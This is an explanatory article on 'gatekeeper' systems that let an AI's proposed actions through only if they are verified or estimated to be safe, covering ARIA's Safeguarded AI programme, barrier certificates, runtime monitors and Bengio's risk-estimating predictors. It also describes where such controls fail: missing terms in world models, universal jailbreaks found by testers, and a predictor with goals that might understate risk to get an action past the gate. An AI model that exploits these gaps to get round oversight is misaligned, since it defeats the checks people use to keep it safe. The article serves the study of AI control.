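# Gatekeeper AI: systems that let AI actions through only if they verify as safe, and how far their authority would reach

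## What is a gatekeeper AI?

A gatekeeper AI is a system that blocks another AI's proposed actions unless they pass a safety check. The check compares each proposal with a mathematical description of the part of the world it would affect and a written statement of which outcomes are unacceptable. AI safety researchers proposed the idea as a way to use powerful AI where mistakes could do serious harm, without first having to establish that the AI itself is trustworthy. Much of its present form comes from David Dalrymple, who set up the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder of high-risk research.

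Electricity grids are a common example. A grid operator has to match supply to demand at every moment by telling generators and batteries how much to produce or absorb, which engineers call dispatch. Doing this for Britain cost £7 billion in 2022/3, according to ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even small improvements would be worth a lot. The job is also getting harder because a net-zero grid will include millions more electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries, too many for conventional central control. Learning programs that each make local decisions while working together might cope, but system operators haven't adopted them because they lack safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

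Suppose an operator installs such an AI anyway, with a gate in front of it. The AI orders a gas plant to ramp down and a group of batteries to discharge, because that is cheaper. Before the order takes effect, a separate program works out how the network would respond under every condition the operator considers possible, including the sudden loss of a transmission line. In one of those conditions, a second line would overload and a county would lose power. The program blocks the order, and a backup controller takes over. This controller is simple and wastes fuel, but engineers have already proved it safe. It runs the grid until the AI proposes something that passes.

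The example is imaginary. In August 2024, when the British programme was starting, the article *„Nicht in den Abgrund hineinfahren“* in the German technology magazine t3n described gatekeepers as purely hypothetical.

### The parts of the check

The refusal in the grid case depends first on a **world model**, a mathematical description of the part of the world that an action can affect, including what is uncertain about it. For a grid, the model covers the lines and their limits, the generators, the equations for how power flows change from second to second, and the expected range of weather and demand. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, wants teams of people to audit these models because every verdict depends on them. If the model omits a line, for example, the check cannot detect that the line will overload.

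A **safety specification** is a formal statement of which outcomes count as unacceptable and how improbable they must be. "No blackouts" is unworkable as a specification because storms cause blackouts whatever the AI does. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been unharmed had the AI done nothing must stay below one in ten thousand. Applying this to a grid requires defining "nothing", because a network soon fails if nobody dispatches power. The engineers would have to decide what would run the grid without the AI, perhaps the old control software or the backup controller.

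The **verifier** checks whether a proposal meets the specification in every case the world model allows, whereas a tester checks only some cases. This approach comes from formal verification, a branch of computer science.

Suppose a program receives a requested charging level for a battery and returns either the request or 100, whichever is lower. A tester might try a thousand requests and find that the result never exceeds 100. A formal verifier instead analyzes the program's text. If the request is 100 or less, the program returns the request, which is at most 100. If the request is more than 100, the program returns 100. These are the only two cases, so the result never exceeds 100 for any of the infinitely many possible requests, including those nobody tests.

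Engineers have applied this style of reasoning well beyond toy programs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second edition of the programme's thesis (May 2026), Ammann cites HACMS, a research programme of the American defence agency DARPA. Its formally verified components, including the microkernel seL4 (a microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system), withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. Ammann concedes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, but is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

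A proof about a microkernel concerns what the software does, whereas the grid operator wants to know what happens to power lines and lights. Dalrymple observes that a specification that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs can capture some useful properties, such as resistance to maliciously distorted inputs, but not any kind of physical safety. A gatekeeper therefore needs a world model, which makes the task much more ambitious than most formal verification to date.

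The last part is the **proof certificate**, which is evidence of safety that may be hard to find but that a small trusted program can check. Similarly, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute, wherever the numbers came from. ARIA describes its certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. Because a faulty argument will fail the check, an untrusted AI can search for the proof, perhaps even the same AI that proposes the action. People need to trust only the checker, the world model and the specification.

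### Degrees of guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) grouped several research programmes into one family. Approaches in this family aim to give AI systems high-assurance, quantitative safety guarantees by combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Gatekeepers are one such approach. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, so the guarantee is always relative to both.

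Each of the three parts can be weak or strong, and the paper grades them separately. The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data |
| 1 | A learned simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature |
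| 3 | Causal models with probabilities, fully audited by human experts |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound simplifications of fundamental physics |
| 5 | No model needed, because the guarantee covers all possible worlds |

Specifications range from level 0 (no specification) to level 7 (a complete account of what people might want in any context). Verifiers range from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10. Ordinary testing falls in the lower part of the verifier scale, and strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above.

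A grid gate built on a network model that engineers have audited would have a world model at about level 3. Its specification could be well below level 7, because a list of overloads, voltage violations and injuries covers most of what can go wrong with dispatch. A gate for an AI that manages a hospital or negotiates contracts would need a specification that covers far more of what people value.

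A guarantee can mislead when it scores high on one scale and low on another. A flawless proof (level 10) about a simulator at level 1 shows only that the AI behaves well inside a simulator that nobody understands. A claim that a system is "guaranteed safe" therefore means little without all three scores. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* allows for some of this weakness by including backup systems and limited deployment periods, so that a guarantee has to hold only for a set time.

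### Why testing did not satisfy them

Developers and governments mostly judge AI systems by testing them. In an evaluation, testers give a model a fixed set of questions, sample its answers and estimate how often it behaves unsafely. If the rate is low enough, the developer releases the model. In red-teaming, skilled people try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, and the developer releases the model if they fail to provoke anything unsafe.

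Dalrymple objects that an unsafe answer shows there is a problem, but a clean record gives little confidence about prompts that nobody tried. Users also build models into software that calls them repeatedly, which creates operating conditions far beyond any list of questions. Red-teamers are more inventive, but there are few of them, and they cannot try everything either.

The arithmetic of sampling supports his claim, within limits. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that *p* is below one in ten thousand, a tester needs enough clean trials to bring that chance below 0.05 when *p* is one in ten thousand, which takes about 30,000. This is feasible for many systems, but the result applies only to conditions like those in the sample. An operator would learn almost nothing from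 30,000 ordinary days of simulated dispatch about a day when two undersea cables fail during a storm, and an attacker will look for the conditions that the testers missed.

Dalrymple asks for a different kind of claim, that the probability of an unsafe course of events stays under the limit for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones. A proof can establish this where a finite sample of tests alone cannot, but only for the conditions that the world model includes. Testing on real equipment is still worthwhile because it can reveal faults that the modellers never thought of. t3n reported that the programme aims to supplement human tests with mathematical analysis, which seems the more defensible version of the argument.

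The worry about testing has remained since then. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, found in its first trends report that every system it tested was vulnerable to some sort of bypass. Over successive generations of models, though, the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across the board, rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Several hours is still a modest obstacle to a determined attacker. Testing nonetheless remains the standard. In October 2026, the institute was evaluating the newest generation of models in much the same way, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

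### Refusing a system, refusing an action

A gatekeeper can check an AI system once, before it goes into use (a **deployment gate**), or check each action while the system runs (an **action gate**). Dalrymple's main scheme is a deployment gate, in which the operator deploys the autonomous system after the whole system has been covered by a proof. A footnote describes an action gate. Before every action, the verifier must certify that the backup controller could still bring the plant (the system being controlled) back to safety afterwards. If the certificate fails or arrives late, the backup takes over.

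A deployment gate may have months to find a proof, but the proof has to cover everything the AI might do in any condition it might meet. An action gate has to check only one order, given in a known state of the grid, but may have only seconds to do it. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an online survey of the field, reserves the word "gatekeeper" for an intermediary that lets only provably safe actions through. ARIA uses the word for both kinds of gate, which makes sense for a question about authority, since either can stop an AI from operating.

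Simpler action gates are already on sale. The British company FIOR offers a gateway that identifies AI agents, controls their permissions and blocks unauthorised actions before they execute, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*, which relies largely on the company's own account. Because such a product checks only identity and permissions, it would let the dispatcher in the grid case, which has every permission it needs, issue an order that would black out a county. A gatekeeper in Dalrymple's sense has to predict the consequences of an action, which makes it both appealing and difficult.

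Gatekeepers work by **default refusal**, meaning they block any action that nobody has shown to be safe. Some of the actions they block will be harmless but too complicated to prove safe. This gives gatekeepers more influence than the word "check" suggests, because any gap in the models or proof methods limits what the AI may do.

A gatekeeper is weaker than a guardian, a system that acts on its own initiative, for instance by finding a hostile AI on somebody else's computers and disabling it. Dalrymple's thesis allows for both. The gatekeeper confines AI within particular applications, while one eventual use he foresees for AI with quantitative guarantees is to defend humanity against "rogue AIs". The distinction is slightly less clear on a power grid, where a backup controller has to dispatch power after the gatekeeper refuses an action. But that controller follows a rule its designers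 fixed in advance, and its only goal is a stable, safe state.

### One plant, one sector or the whole economy

A gatekeeper's **remit** is the range of actions and actors it is entitled to block. The smallest remit covers one plant or one network, where the operator installs the gatekeeper, chooses its specification and can presumably remove it. The ARIA launch statement describes this scale when it refers to guardrails "for a given application", and Dalrymple committed to showing a working proof of concept in at least one narrow domain.

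A sector-sized remit would cover every firm in an industry. Nobody has explicitly proposed one for medicines, but work in that industry suggests what it would need. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page describes a team, led by the start-up HASH, that interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved. Companies that share such models could also adopt a common specification, and a regulator could then require all of them to pass the same check.

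In the broadest version, no powerful AI would act anywhere in the economy without passing a gatekeeper's check. Parts of Dalrymple's thesis point in this direction. He calls the gatekeeper workflow a potential "universal solution" for many valuable uses of AI, and describes the underlying tools as the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that could let parties verify that each other's AI systems comply with internationally agreed norms. He hoped scientists worldwide would agree on a path that uses frontier AI only within arrangements that carry quantitative guarantees.

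These passages can be read in two ways. The method might be universal, with thousands of separate gates that share a set of tools and are controlled by whoever runs each plant. That would leave most decisions where they are now. Or the authority might be universal, so that no AI system could operate anywhere without proving that it meets common norms. Whoever held that authority would in effect have a veto over a large part of economic life.

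ARIA has narrowed its ambitions since announcing a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), and Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely. But one funding agency's plans do not settle how far a gatekeeper's authority would reach if it worked. If it succeeded on a single power grid, its authority might stay there, spread to the rest of the sector, or eventually cover AI across the whole economy. This remit is distinct from the **modelled area**, the part of the world that a gatekeeper must describe to judge an action. A gatekeeper allowed to refuse only one operator's orders might still need to model the gas network, the weather and, in Dalrymple's example, an epidemic lockdown that changes the demand for power.

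## How does a gatekeeper check a proposed action?

Suppose an AI that runs a waterworks proposes to pump 6 units of water into a storage tank that already holds 80. The tank must never hold more than 90, and rain or a leaking valve can also add water. The gatekeeper must approve or reject the action before the pump starts. People and AI systems do most of the work for this check much earlier, when they describe the tank and decide what counts as an accident.

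### Building the model and finding the proof

In the workflow Dalrymple set out for ARIA, developers further train several copies of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems), each for a different job. One copy discusses risks and benefits with groups of people and turns their conclusions into proposed changes to the safety specification. Other copies question scientists, read papers or analyse measurements, and propose changes to the world model. For the tank, one might read the pump's capacity off an engineering drawing while another uses old sensor readings to estimate how much rain gets in.

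These proposals go into a version control system, which programmers use to record every change to a piece of software. People review each change before it becomes part of the model or the specification. Another copy of the frontier model then searches for a proof that the AI in charge of the waterworks meets the approved specification. It sends the resulting proof certificate to a small checking program that engineers have verified. If the certificate passes, the AI can go into service.

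When a proof fails, the verifier can sometimes produce a counterexample, a specific set of conditions in which the AI would break the specification, such as heavy rain just after the pump has started. Dalrymple suggested adding these cases to the AI's training and then trying the proof again.

He also set different limits on how capable each AI may be. The AIs that draft the model and the specification stay at roughly human level, while those that search for proofs or run the plant may be far more capable than any person. This is probably because only human reviewers check the drafts, and they could miss a subtle error made by a much more capable AI. The AIs that search for proofs need no such limit because the checking program rejects faulty proofs, though it can't detect errors in the model or the specification.

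Even if the proof were valid, Dalrymple would leave the decision of whether to deploy the AI to groups of stakeholders, who would compare the proven limit on risk with the expected benefits.

This workflow is for a deployment gate. An action gate can use the same approved model and specification, but must repeat the final check for every action.

### Which harms count

In slightly simplified notation, Dalrymple's sample specification, which compares the AI with one that does nothing, reads:

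P[ for some person *v*: Harmed(*v*, AI, *ω*) and not Harmed(*v*, DoNothing, *ω*) ] < 10⁻⁴

The symbol *ω* stands for one possible outcome of everything the model leaves uncertain, including how much it rains, which parts fail and who is standing downhill from the tank. The world model simulates each *ω* twice, once with the AI in control and once with the AI doing nothing. The total probability of every *ω* in which at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second must be below one in ten thousand.

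Using the same *ω* in both runs separates the AI's effects from bad luck. For example, if a house floods in a storm, the flood doesn't count if it would have happened whatever the AI did, but it does count if it happened only because the AI filled the tank beforehand.

The formula counts cases regardless of the number of victims, so a flood that drowns a thousand people weighs no more than one that injures a single person. Rescues also do not offset harms. If the AI saves ten people in a storm but its actions injure an eleventh, the storm still counts against it. An operator most worried about large disasters would need a second, stricter limit for them.

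The formula also doesn't specify what period the limit covers, which matters a great deal for an action gate. An AI that gives an order every five minutes gives 105,120 orders a year. If each order could carry a risk of just under one in ten thousand, the operator should expect up to about ten harmful events a year. To keep the risk for the whole year below one in ten thousand, the average risk per order could be only about one in a billion.

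### When nobody knows the probability

To calculate the probability of harm, the gatekeeper needs a probability for each *ω*, which people often don't know. A manufacturer may have records from thousands of valves that show how often they stick, but no comparable record exists for a new kind of attack on the control software. Dalrymple wanted a modelling language that could handle both Bayesian uncertainty, where people can assign probabilities, and Knightian uncertainty, where they can't.

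His proposed solution is a **credal set**, the set of all probability distributions that engineers consider compatible with the evidence. They use it when they can't justify a single distribution. A proposal passes only if it meets the specification under every distribution in the set.

For example, suppose an action will harm someone only if a relief valve sticks. From long experience, engineers estimate the probability of sticking at between 0.00002 and 0.00008. Even the upper end is below the limit of 0.0001, so the action passes. The operator then installs a new type of valve with a much shorter record, and the engineers can say only that the probability is between 0.00001 and 0.00015. The same action now fails because the upper end is above the limit, even though the new valve may well be better than the old one and the midpoint of its range, 0.00008, would have passed.

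The gatekeeper can therefore block an action because too little is known about its risk. An operator could get the action approved without changing the plant, by collecting enough records to bring the upper end of the range below 0.0001. Gates that estimate risk, which Dalrymple later brought into the programme's scope, might accept the new valve sooner because they don't always need a proven upper limit.

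The credal sets in the thesis are convex, which means that any blend of two distributions in a set is also in that set. A blend never makes harm more probable than the worse of the two distributions does, so the verifier has to check only the extremes. For the new valve, it can check 0.00015 and skip the lower probabilities.

The largest possible credal set contains every distribution over some range of events. If the engineers know only that rain and leaks add between 0 and 3 units to the tank, the set includes the distribution in which they always add 3. If 3 units are enough to cause an overflow, the worst-case probability of an overflow is 1, and the gatekeeper must refuse the action. With a set this large, the gatekeeper doesn't need to calculate probabilities and only has to check whether the worst case is safe.

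### A certificate for random events

Even when engineers have probabilities, the verifier cannot simulate a system's whole future, because the system may run for years and could become unsafe at any moment. Some proof certificates avoid this problem by reducing the endless future to a check on a single step.

One such certificate is a function *B* that gives every state of the system a number, which works as a danger score. The conditions, as Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025), in *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, state them, are:

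- *B* is never negative.
- *B* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- *B* is at most γ (a number between 0 and 1) in every state where the system can start.
- From any safe state, the expected value of *B* one step later is no higher than its value now.

If all four conditions hold, the probability that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most γ.

A comparison with gambling explains why. A gambler starts with 10 pence, never bets more than she has, and plays only games that are fair or worse than fair. She goes home if she reaches £1. Her expected wealth can never rise above 10 pence. If her chance of reaching £1 were more than 10 per cent, her expected wealth would be more than 10 pence, so her chance is at most 10 per cent. *B* behaves like her money, with γ as the starting sum and reaching £1 as the accident.

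The general theorem is Ville's inequality, which *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) applies to systems controlled by neural networks. If a quantity is never negative and its expected value never rises, the probability that it ever reaches *c* is at most its expected starting value divided by *c*. The certificate uses *c* = 1.

Here is a complete certificate for a toy transformer on a power grid. Every minute, its temperature rises by one degree with probability 1/3 or falls by one degree with probability 2/3. It is unsafe at 100 degrees or more. Let *B* = 2^(*x* − 100), where *x* is the temperature. *B* is never negative, and it is at least 1 at every unsafe temperature. A rise of one degree doubles *B* and a fall halves it, so its expected value after a minute is (1/3 × 2*B*) + (2/3 × *B*/2) = *B*, which means the expected value never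 rises.

If the transformer starts at 86 degrees, *B* is 2⁻¹⁴, or 1 in 16,384, which is within a limit of 1 in 10,000. At 87 degrees, *B* is 1 in 8,192, which exceeds that limit. A gatekeeper could therefore approve an order that leaves the transformer at 86 degrees and refuse one that leaves it at 87. A few lines of algebra are enough to check the function, although devising it takes some ingenuity.

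Realistic systems rarely have such simple solutions. Usually a program picks a template, such as a polynomial of a certain degree, and searches for coefficients that satisfy the conditions. Oumer and colleagues tried this on a system with a single variable, which starts between 2 and 2.3 and is unsafe between 1.6 and 1.9. At each step, the variable halves and picks up a little random noise. A polynomial of degree three guaranteed only a 0.6 per cent probability of safety. Degree six raised this to 10.8 per cent and degree ten to 38.9 per cent.

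The system itself is almost perfectly safe. Without noise, the first step takes the variable to 1.15 or less, and it would take noise of nine standard deviations to push it back up to 1.6. The guarantee is low because the polynomials can't fall steeply enough from 1 in the unsafe region to almost 0 at the starting point, so a gatekeeper that relied on them would refuse a harmless system.

Oumer and colleagues got better guarantees by combining several simple functions, and by letting the expected value rise for a few steps as long as it comes down again by the end of them. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (2025) describes other conditions that are necessary as well as sufficient, so a suitable function exists whenever the property being checked holds, though someone still has to find it.

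When the certificate is a neural network, checking it can be hard, because the conditions must hold at every point of a continuous space. Oumer and colleagues cite researchers who computed certificates in about two minutes, but verification could run for six hours, at which point the program gave up. This is a problem for a scheme in which certificates are meant to be hard to find but easy to check. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) still calls enforcing the conditions everywhere an open challenge, and tries to build them into the network's training.

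The guarantees can also fall far short of Dalrymple's target of one failure in ten thousand. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to steer a simulated agent through nine rooms without touching the walls, and trained certificates alongside them. They got no guarantee for the whole journey at once, so they split it into legs. One leg had a guaranteed success rate of 72.3 per cent, and a leg that continued from it had 61.5 per cent. Together, the two legs had a guaranteed success rate of only about 44 per cent, although the agent never touched a wall in the trajectories they plotted. Success meant reaching the goal as well as avoiding the walls, which is harder to prove than safety alone.

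Engineers can make the task easier by certifying that a system is safe for a limited time rather than forever. *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018) lets the expected value of *B* rise by a small amount *c* at each step. The probability of an accident within *T* steps is then at most γ + *cT*. If γ is 0.00004, *c* is one billionth and each step takes a second, the bound reaches one in ten thousand after 60,000 seconds, or nearly 17 hours. An operator who accepts no more risk than that would need a new certificate by then.

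### Always keeping a way back

An action gate checks only that the backup controller could still return the system to a safe state after each action, so it doesn't have to prove anything about the AI's long-term behaviour. Engineers have long used this principle in the simplex architecture. In the original version, they have to prove beforehand that the backup controller is safe, which is difficult for systems with complicated physics.

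Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed that requirement. They treat the backup controller as untrustworthy too, and have the verifier check each plan it produces. Every step goes as follows:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. The backup controller drafts a plan that begins with this command and then takes the plant somewhere it can stay safe.
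3. The verifier works out what the plan would do under every disturbance in the model. If the plant always stays safe, the new plan replaces the one in memory. If it doesn't, or if the verifier runs out of time, the old plan stays.
4. The plant carries out the first command of the plan in memory and keeps the rest for the next step.

The proof that this works uses induction. Engineers first store a plan they know is safe. At each step, the verifier either replaces it with another safe plan or keeps the rest of the old one, which is still safe because the old plan allowed for every disturbance. The memory therefore always holds a safe plan, and the plant carries out commands only from that memory. This holds even if the AI and the backup controller both produce nonsense, as long as the verifier and the model of the plant are right.

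A safe plan has to stay safe indefinitely. A car's plan can end with the car pulling over and stopping, and a group of aircraft can fly in separate circles until a person intervenes. A power grid can't keep repeating the same orders to power stations, because those orders would fail as soon as demand changed. Its plan would have to end with a control rule that responds to demand, and engineers would need to prove that rule safe.

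The induction guarantees safety but not usefulness, since it also holds for a verifier that rejects every plan. Mehmood and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, giving three conditions under which the AI keeps full control. Each of the AI's commands must leave a safe way back, the backup controller must find a safe plan whenever one exists, and the verifier must recognise every safe plan. Few real verifiers could meet the last condition for a complicated system.

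Tests of the design used simulated F-16 fighter aircraft flying towards each other from the edge of a circle. The backup controller was a set of neural networks for avoiding collisions, based on a system designed for two aircraft. Without the gate, it let two aircraft in a group of three pass within 175 feet of each other. With the gate set to keep aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart, the closest they came was 1,602 feet. In a test with four aircraft, the flights were safe with or without the gate, but the routes were much more direct with it because it intervened only when necessary.

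The gate also kept fifteen aircraft apart, with a closest approach of 1,500.5 feet. That result depends heavily on the model, because the verifier simulated only one predicted path for each aircraft, and an unexpected gust could easily use up the half-foot margin over 1,500 feet. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for sensor errors and disturbances in a test with seven simulated robots. A laptop took about two milliseconds to work out everywhere the robots might go, but these robots have simple equations of motion, which makes them much easier to analyse than aircraft.

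An action gate can check only as much as its speed allows. The aircraft simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft. With fifteen aircraft on one processor, it would run at less than four times real time. If a decision were due every two seconds, it could simulate only about seven seconds ahead, so a working system would need faster or parallel hardware.

### The verdict on the tank

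Checking an action on the tank takes only arithmetic. The tank now holds 80 units and must stay at or below 90. Rain and leaks add between 0 and 3 units per step, and nobody has assigned probabilities to the amounts. The backup plan is to open a drain that removes 5 units per step. We first assume that the drain can open in time for the step after the AI's action.

The AI asks to add 6 units. In the worst case, the tank then holds 80 + 6 + 3 = 89, which is within the limit. After that, the drain removes 5 units per step and disturbances add at most 3, so the level falls by at least 2 per step. The gatekeeper therefore approves the request. If the AI had asked to add 8 units, the worst case would have been 91, and the gatekeeper would have refused, even though most amounts of rain would not have caused an overflow.

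Now suppose the drain takes one step to open. After the AI's action, disturbances can add another 3 units before any water leaves. The worst-case level after the action must therefore be 87 or less, so the gatekeeper has to refuse the 6 units it approved before.

| AI's request | Worst level after the action | Worst level one step later, fast drain | Worst level one step later, slow drain | Verdict with fast drain | Verdict with slow drain |
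|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 | 87 | 85 | 90 | Approve | Approve |
| Add 6 | 89 | 87 | 92 | Approve | Refuse |
| Add 8 | 91 | 89 | 94 | Refuse | Refuse |

A gate that checked only one step ahead would have approved the 6 units in both cases, since 89 is below 90. It would have detected the danger only when it was too late to drain the tank.

A better backup lets the gatekeeper allow more actions. With the fast drain, the AI can add up to 7 units, but with the slow one it can add only 4. If the drain could remove only 2 units per step, disturbances could add water faster than it drained, and the tank might eventually overflow even if the AI never added anything. No safe plan would exist, so the induction couldn't begin. An operator who wants a less restrictive gatekeeper may therefore benefit more from buying a bigger drain than from improving the verifier.

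The example also contains an error that a proof can't catch. The backup plan keeps the drain open indefinitely, which would empty the tank and leave the town without water. The specification permits this because it sets no minimum level.

### Watching for signs that the model is wrong

All these verdicts depend on the model describing the real plant. **Run-time monitoring** looks for evidence that it doesn't. Dalrymple wanted monitors to track the measurements that the safety proof relies on and raise an alarm when they stop matching the model. The proof identifies the assumptions worth monitoring. For the tank, the most important is that disturbances never add more than 3 units per step.

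Suppose the drain is slow and the gatekeeper has approved an addition of 4 units. The model predicts that the tank will then hold between 84 and 87 units, but the sensor reads 87.6. The tank is still below its limit, so an ordinary overflow alarm would not sound. However, something has added 3.6 units, which is impossible under the model, so the monitor raises an alarm and the backup controller starts to open the drain.

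This may still be too late. The drain takes a step to open, and if another 3.6 units arrive in the meantime, the tank will hold 91.2. The engineers could have prevented this by assuming disturbances of up to 4 units. The gatekeeper would then have allowed the AI to add only 2 units instead of 4.

Random systems are harder to monitor because a single surprising reading is only weak evidence that the model is wrong. The toy transformer should warm up in about 17 of every 50 minutes. If it warms up in 30 of them, the model is probably wrong, but by then the transformer has also gained 10 degrees. If it started at 86 degrees, it would be at 96, only 4 degrees from danger.

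A more sensitive monitor would react sooner but raise more false alarms, each of which might switch the plant to a less efficient backup controller. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies alarms for the kind of certificate the transformer uses (a supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises). Its tests of neural systems cover 64 settings, with 50 runs planned for each, and measure how often an alarm goes off. Some settings change the sensors or the wind gusts, as might happen after deployment.

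In the 2026 edition of the programme's thesis, Ammann kept run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence. She also described a combined system in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller share one certificate. The certificate would have to cover the handover between the controllers, including any delay, such as the tank's slow drain.

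## Can a gatekeeper work from estimated risk instead of proof?

The gates for the tank and the transformer could verify actions because engineers had already written down how the equipment behaves. Much of what AI agents do has no such description. Nobody has equations for what happens when an AI answers an angry customer or approves a new supplier, so a gatekeeper that needs a proof would have to refuse these actions or leave them unchecked.

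The main alternative to proving an action safe is to estimate its risk. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to build an AI that only makes predictions and use it to check AIs that act. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes a gate that would reject any proposed action the predictive AI finds likely to cause harm.

A predictor often has several explanations of its data, and they can imply different levels of danger. The gate therefore needs a rule for combining them.

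### Three hypotheses and a threshold

Suppose the AI at the waterworks asks to clean the pipes with a cheaper chemical. The gate refuses any action with more than a 2 per cent chance of making someone ill. The predictor has three hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Probability given the data (posterior) | Chance of illness if true |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical is harmless in these pipes | 0.70 | 0.001 |
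| It sometimes loosens old deposits | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| It reacts with lead joints | 0.05 | 0.4 |

One rule averages the risk estimates, weighted by the posteriors: (0.70 × 0.001) + (0.25 × 0.01) + (0.05 × 0.4) = 0.0232. This is above 0.02, so the gate blocks the action.

Another rule excludes hypotheses with a posterior probability below 0.1 and takes the worst case among the rest. That excludes the lead-joint hypothesis and leaves a risk of 0.01, so the gate approves. Without the cutoff, the worst case is 0.4 and the gate refuses.

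Here the worst-case rule with a cutoff is less cautious than the average, despite its name, because the hypothesis it drops accounts for 0.02 of the 0.0232 average. Whoever sets the cutoff can therefore decide whether the action is allowed without changing the threshold.

### How far a bound can be trusted

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues look for a rule with a guarantee. They imagine a committee whose members have different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. Listening to the most worried member is safe whoever is right, but it lets one member with an implausible theory block everything. Their rules therefore depend on how plausible each theory is.

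The simpler rule multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability by the probability of harm under it, then picks the hypothesis with the largest product. For the chemical, the products are 0.0007, 0.0025 and 0.02, so the gate picks the lead-joints hypothesis and uses its risk of 0.4. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true risk is no higher than the risk under the chosen hypothesis. They don't say how many observations are enough in general, and the proof requires independent observations from an unchanging source. An AI that runs a plant doesn't meet that requirement, because its actions keep changing what the sensors will record next.

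The other rule does not require independence. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The gate then uses the highest harm probability among the hypotheses kept. When α is 0.1, the rule drops the lead-joints hypothesis because its posterior, 0.05, is less than a tenth of that total. It keeps the hypothesis if α is 0.05 or lower.

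The guarantee depends on how probable the true hypothesis was before any data (its prior). If α is less than δ times that prior, the true hypothesis stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof applies Ville's inequality to one divided by the posterior of the true hypothesis. This quantity behaves like the gambler's money, so the chance that it ever grows to 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20.

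This guarantee needs a very low cutoff, α, to give high confidence. Suppose the three hypotheses about the chemical started with equal priors of 1/3. A cutoff of 0.1 then gives less than 70 per cent confidence that the true hypothesis stays in the set. For 99 per cent confidence, α must be below 1/300, so the lead-joints hypothesis stays in the set and the gate refuses the action. With 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, α would have to be below 1 in 100,000. A predictor that considers more hypotheses may therefore have to let more far-fetched ones block an action.

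Both bounds also assume that the true hypothesis is on the list. If the list had no hypothesis about lead joints, the worst case would be 0.01 and the chemical would pass all three rules. A proof has the same weakness when its world model omits a power line.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a known set of features, and a hidden code determines which features pay. There are 1,024 possible codes, all equally likely at the start. The machine explodes if a single payout is too high, so the arms that look most profitable also tend to be the most dangerous. An agent plays up to 25 times while a gate blocks arms whose estimated risk is too high. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

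The gate blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward, and it rarely blocked anything when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed much like a gate that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When α was large, it usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50 per cent chance of exploding.

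With 1,024 equally likely codes, the theory requires a very cautious setting for 95 per cent confidence, with α below about 1 in 20,000. The experiment also favoured the method, because the list of codes was short and always included the true one. Bengio and colleagues name excessive caution as the first of six open problems. The others include how to calculate posteriors for realistic theories and how to correct for errors in a learned predictor.

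For comparison, they gave one gate the true code. Even this gate allowed many explosions when its threshold was a 10 per cent risk per play. They point out that 25 plays at that risk have a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one explosion.

### A predictor without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the predictor part of a design called Scientist AI. Scientist AI has a world model that generates causal explanations of the data and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions with probabilities. It is meant to be non-agentic, meaning it has no goals of its own, because a predictor with goals might understate a risk to get an action through the gate.

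To check an action against a safety rule written in ordinary language, Scientist AI would generate plausible interpretations of the rule and estimate the probability that the action violates at least one of them. It would reject the action if that probability exceeded a threshold. This makes vague rules stricter, since an action with an independent 1 per cent chance of violating each of three interpretations has about a 3 per cent chance of violating at least one.

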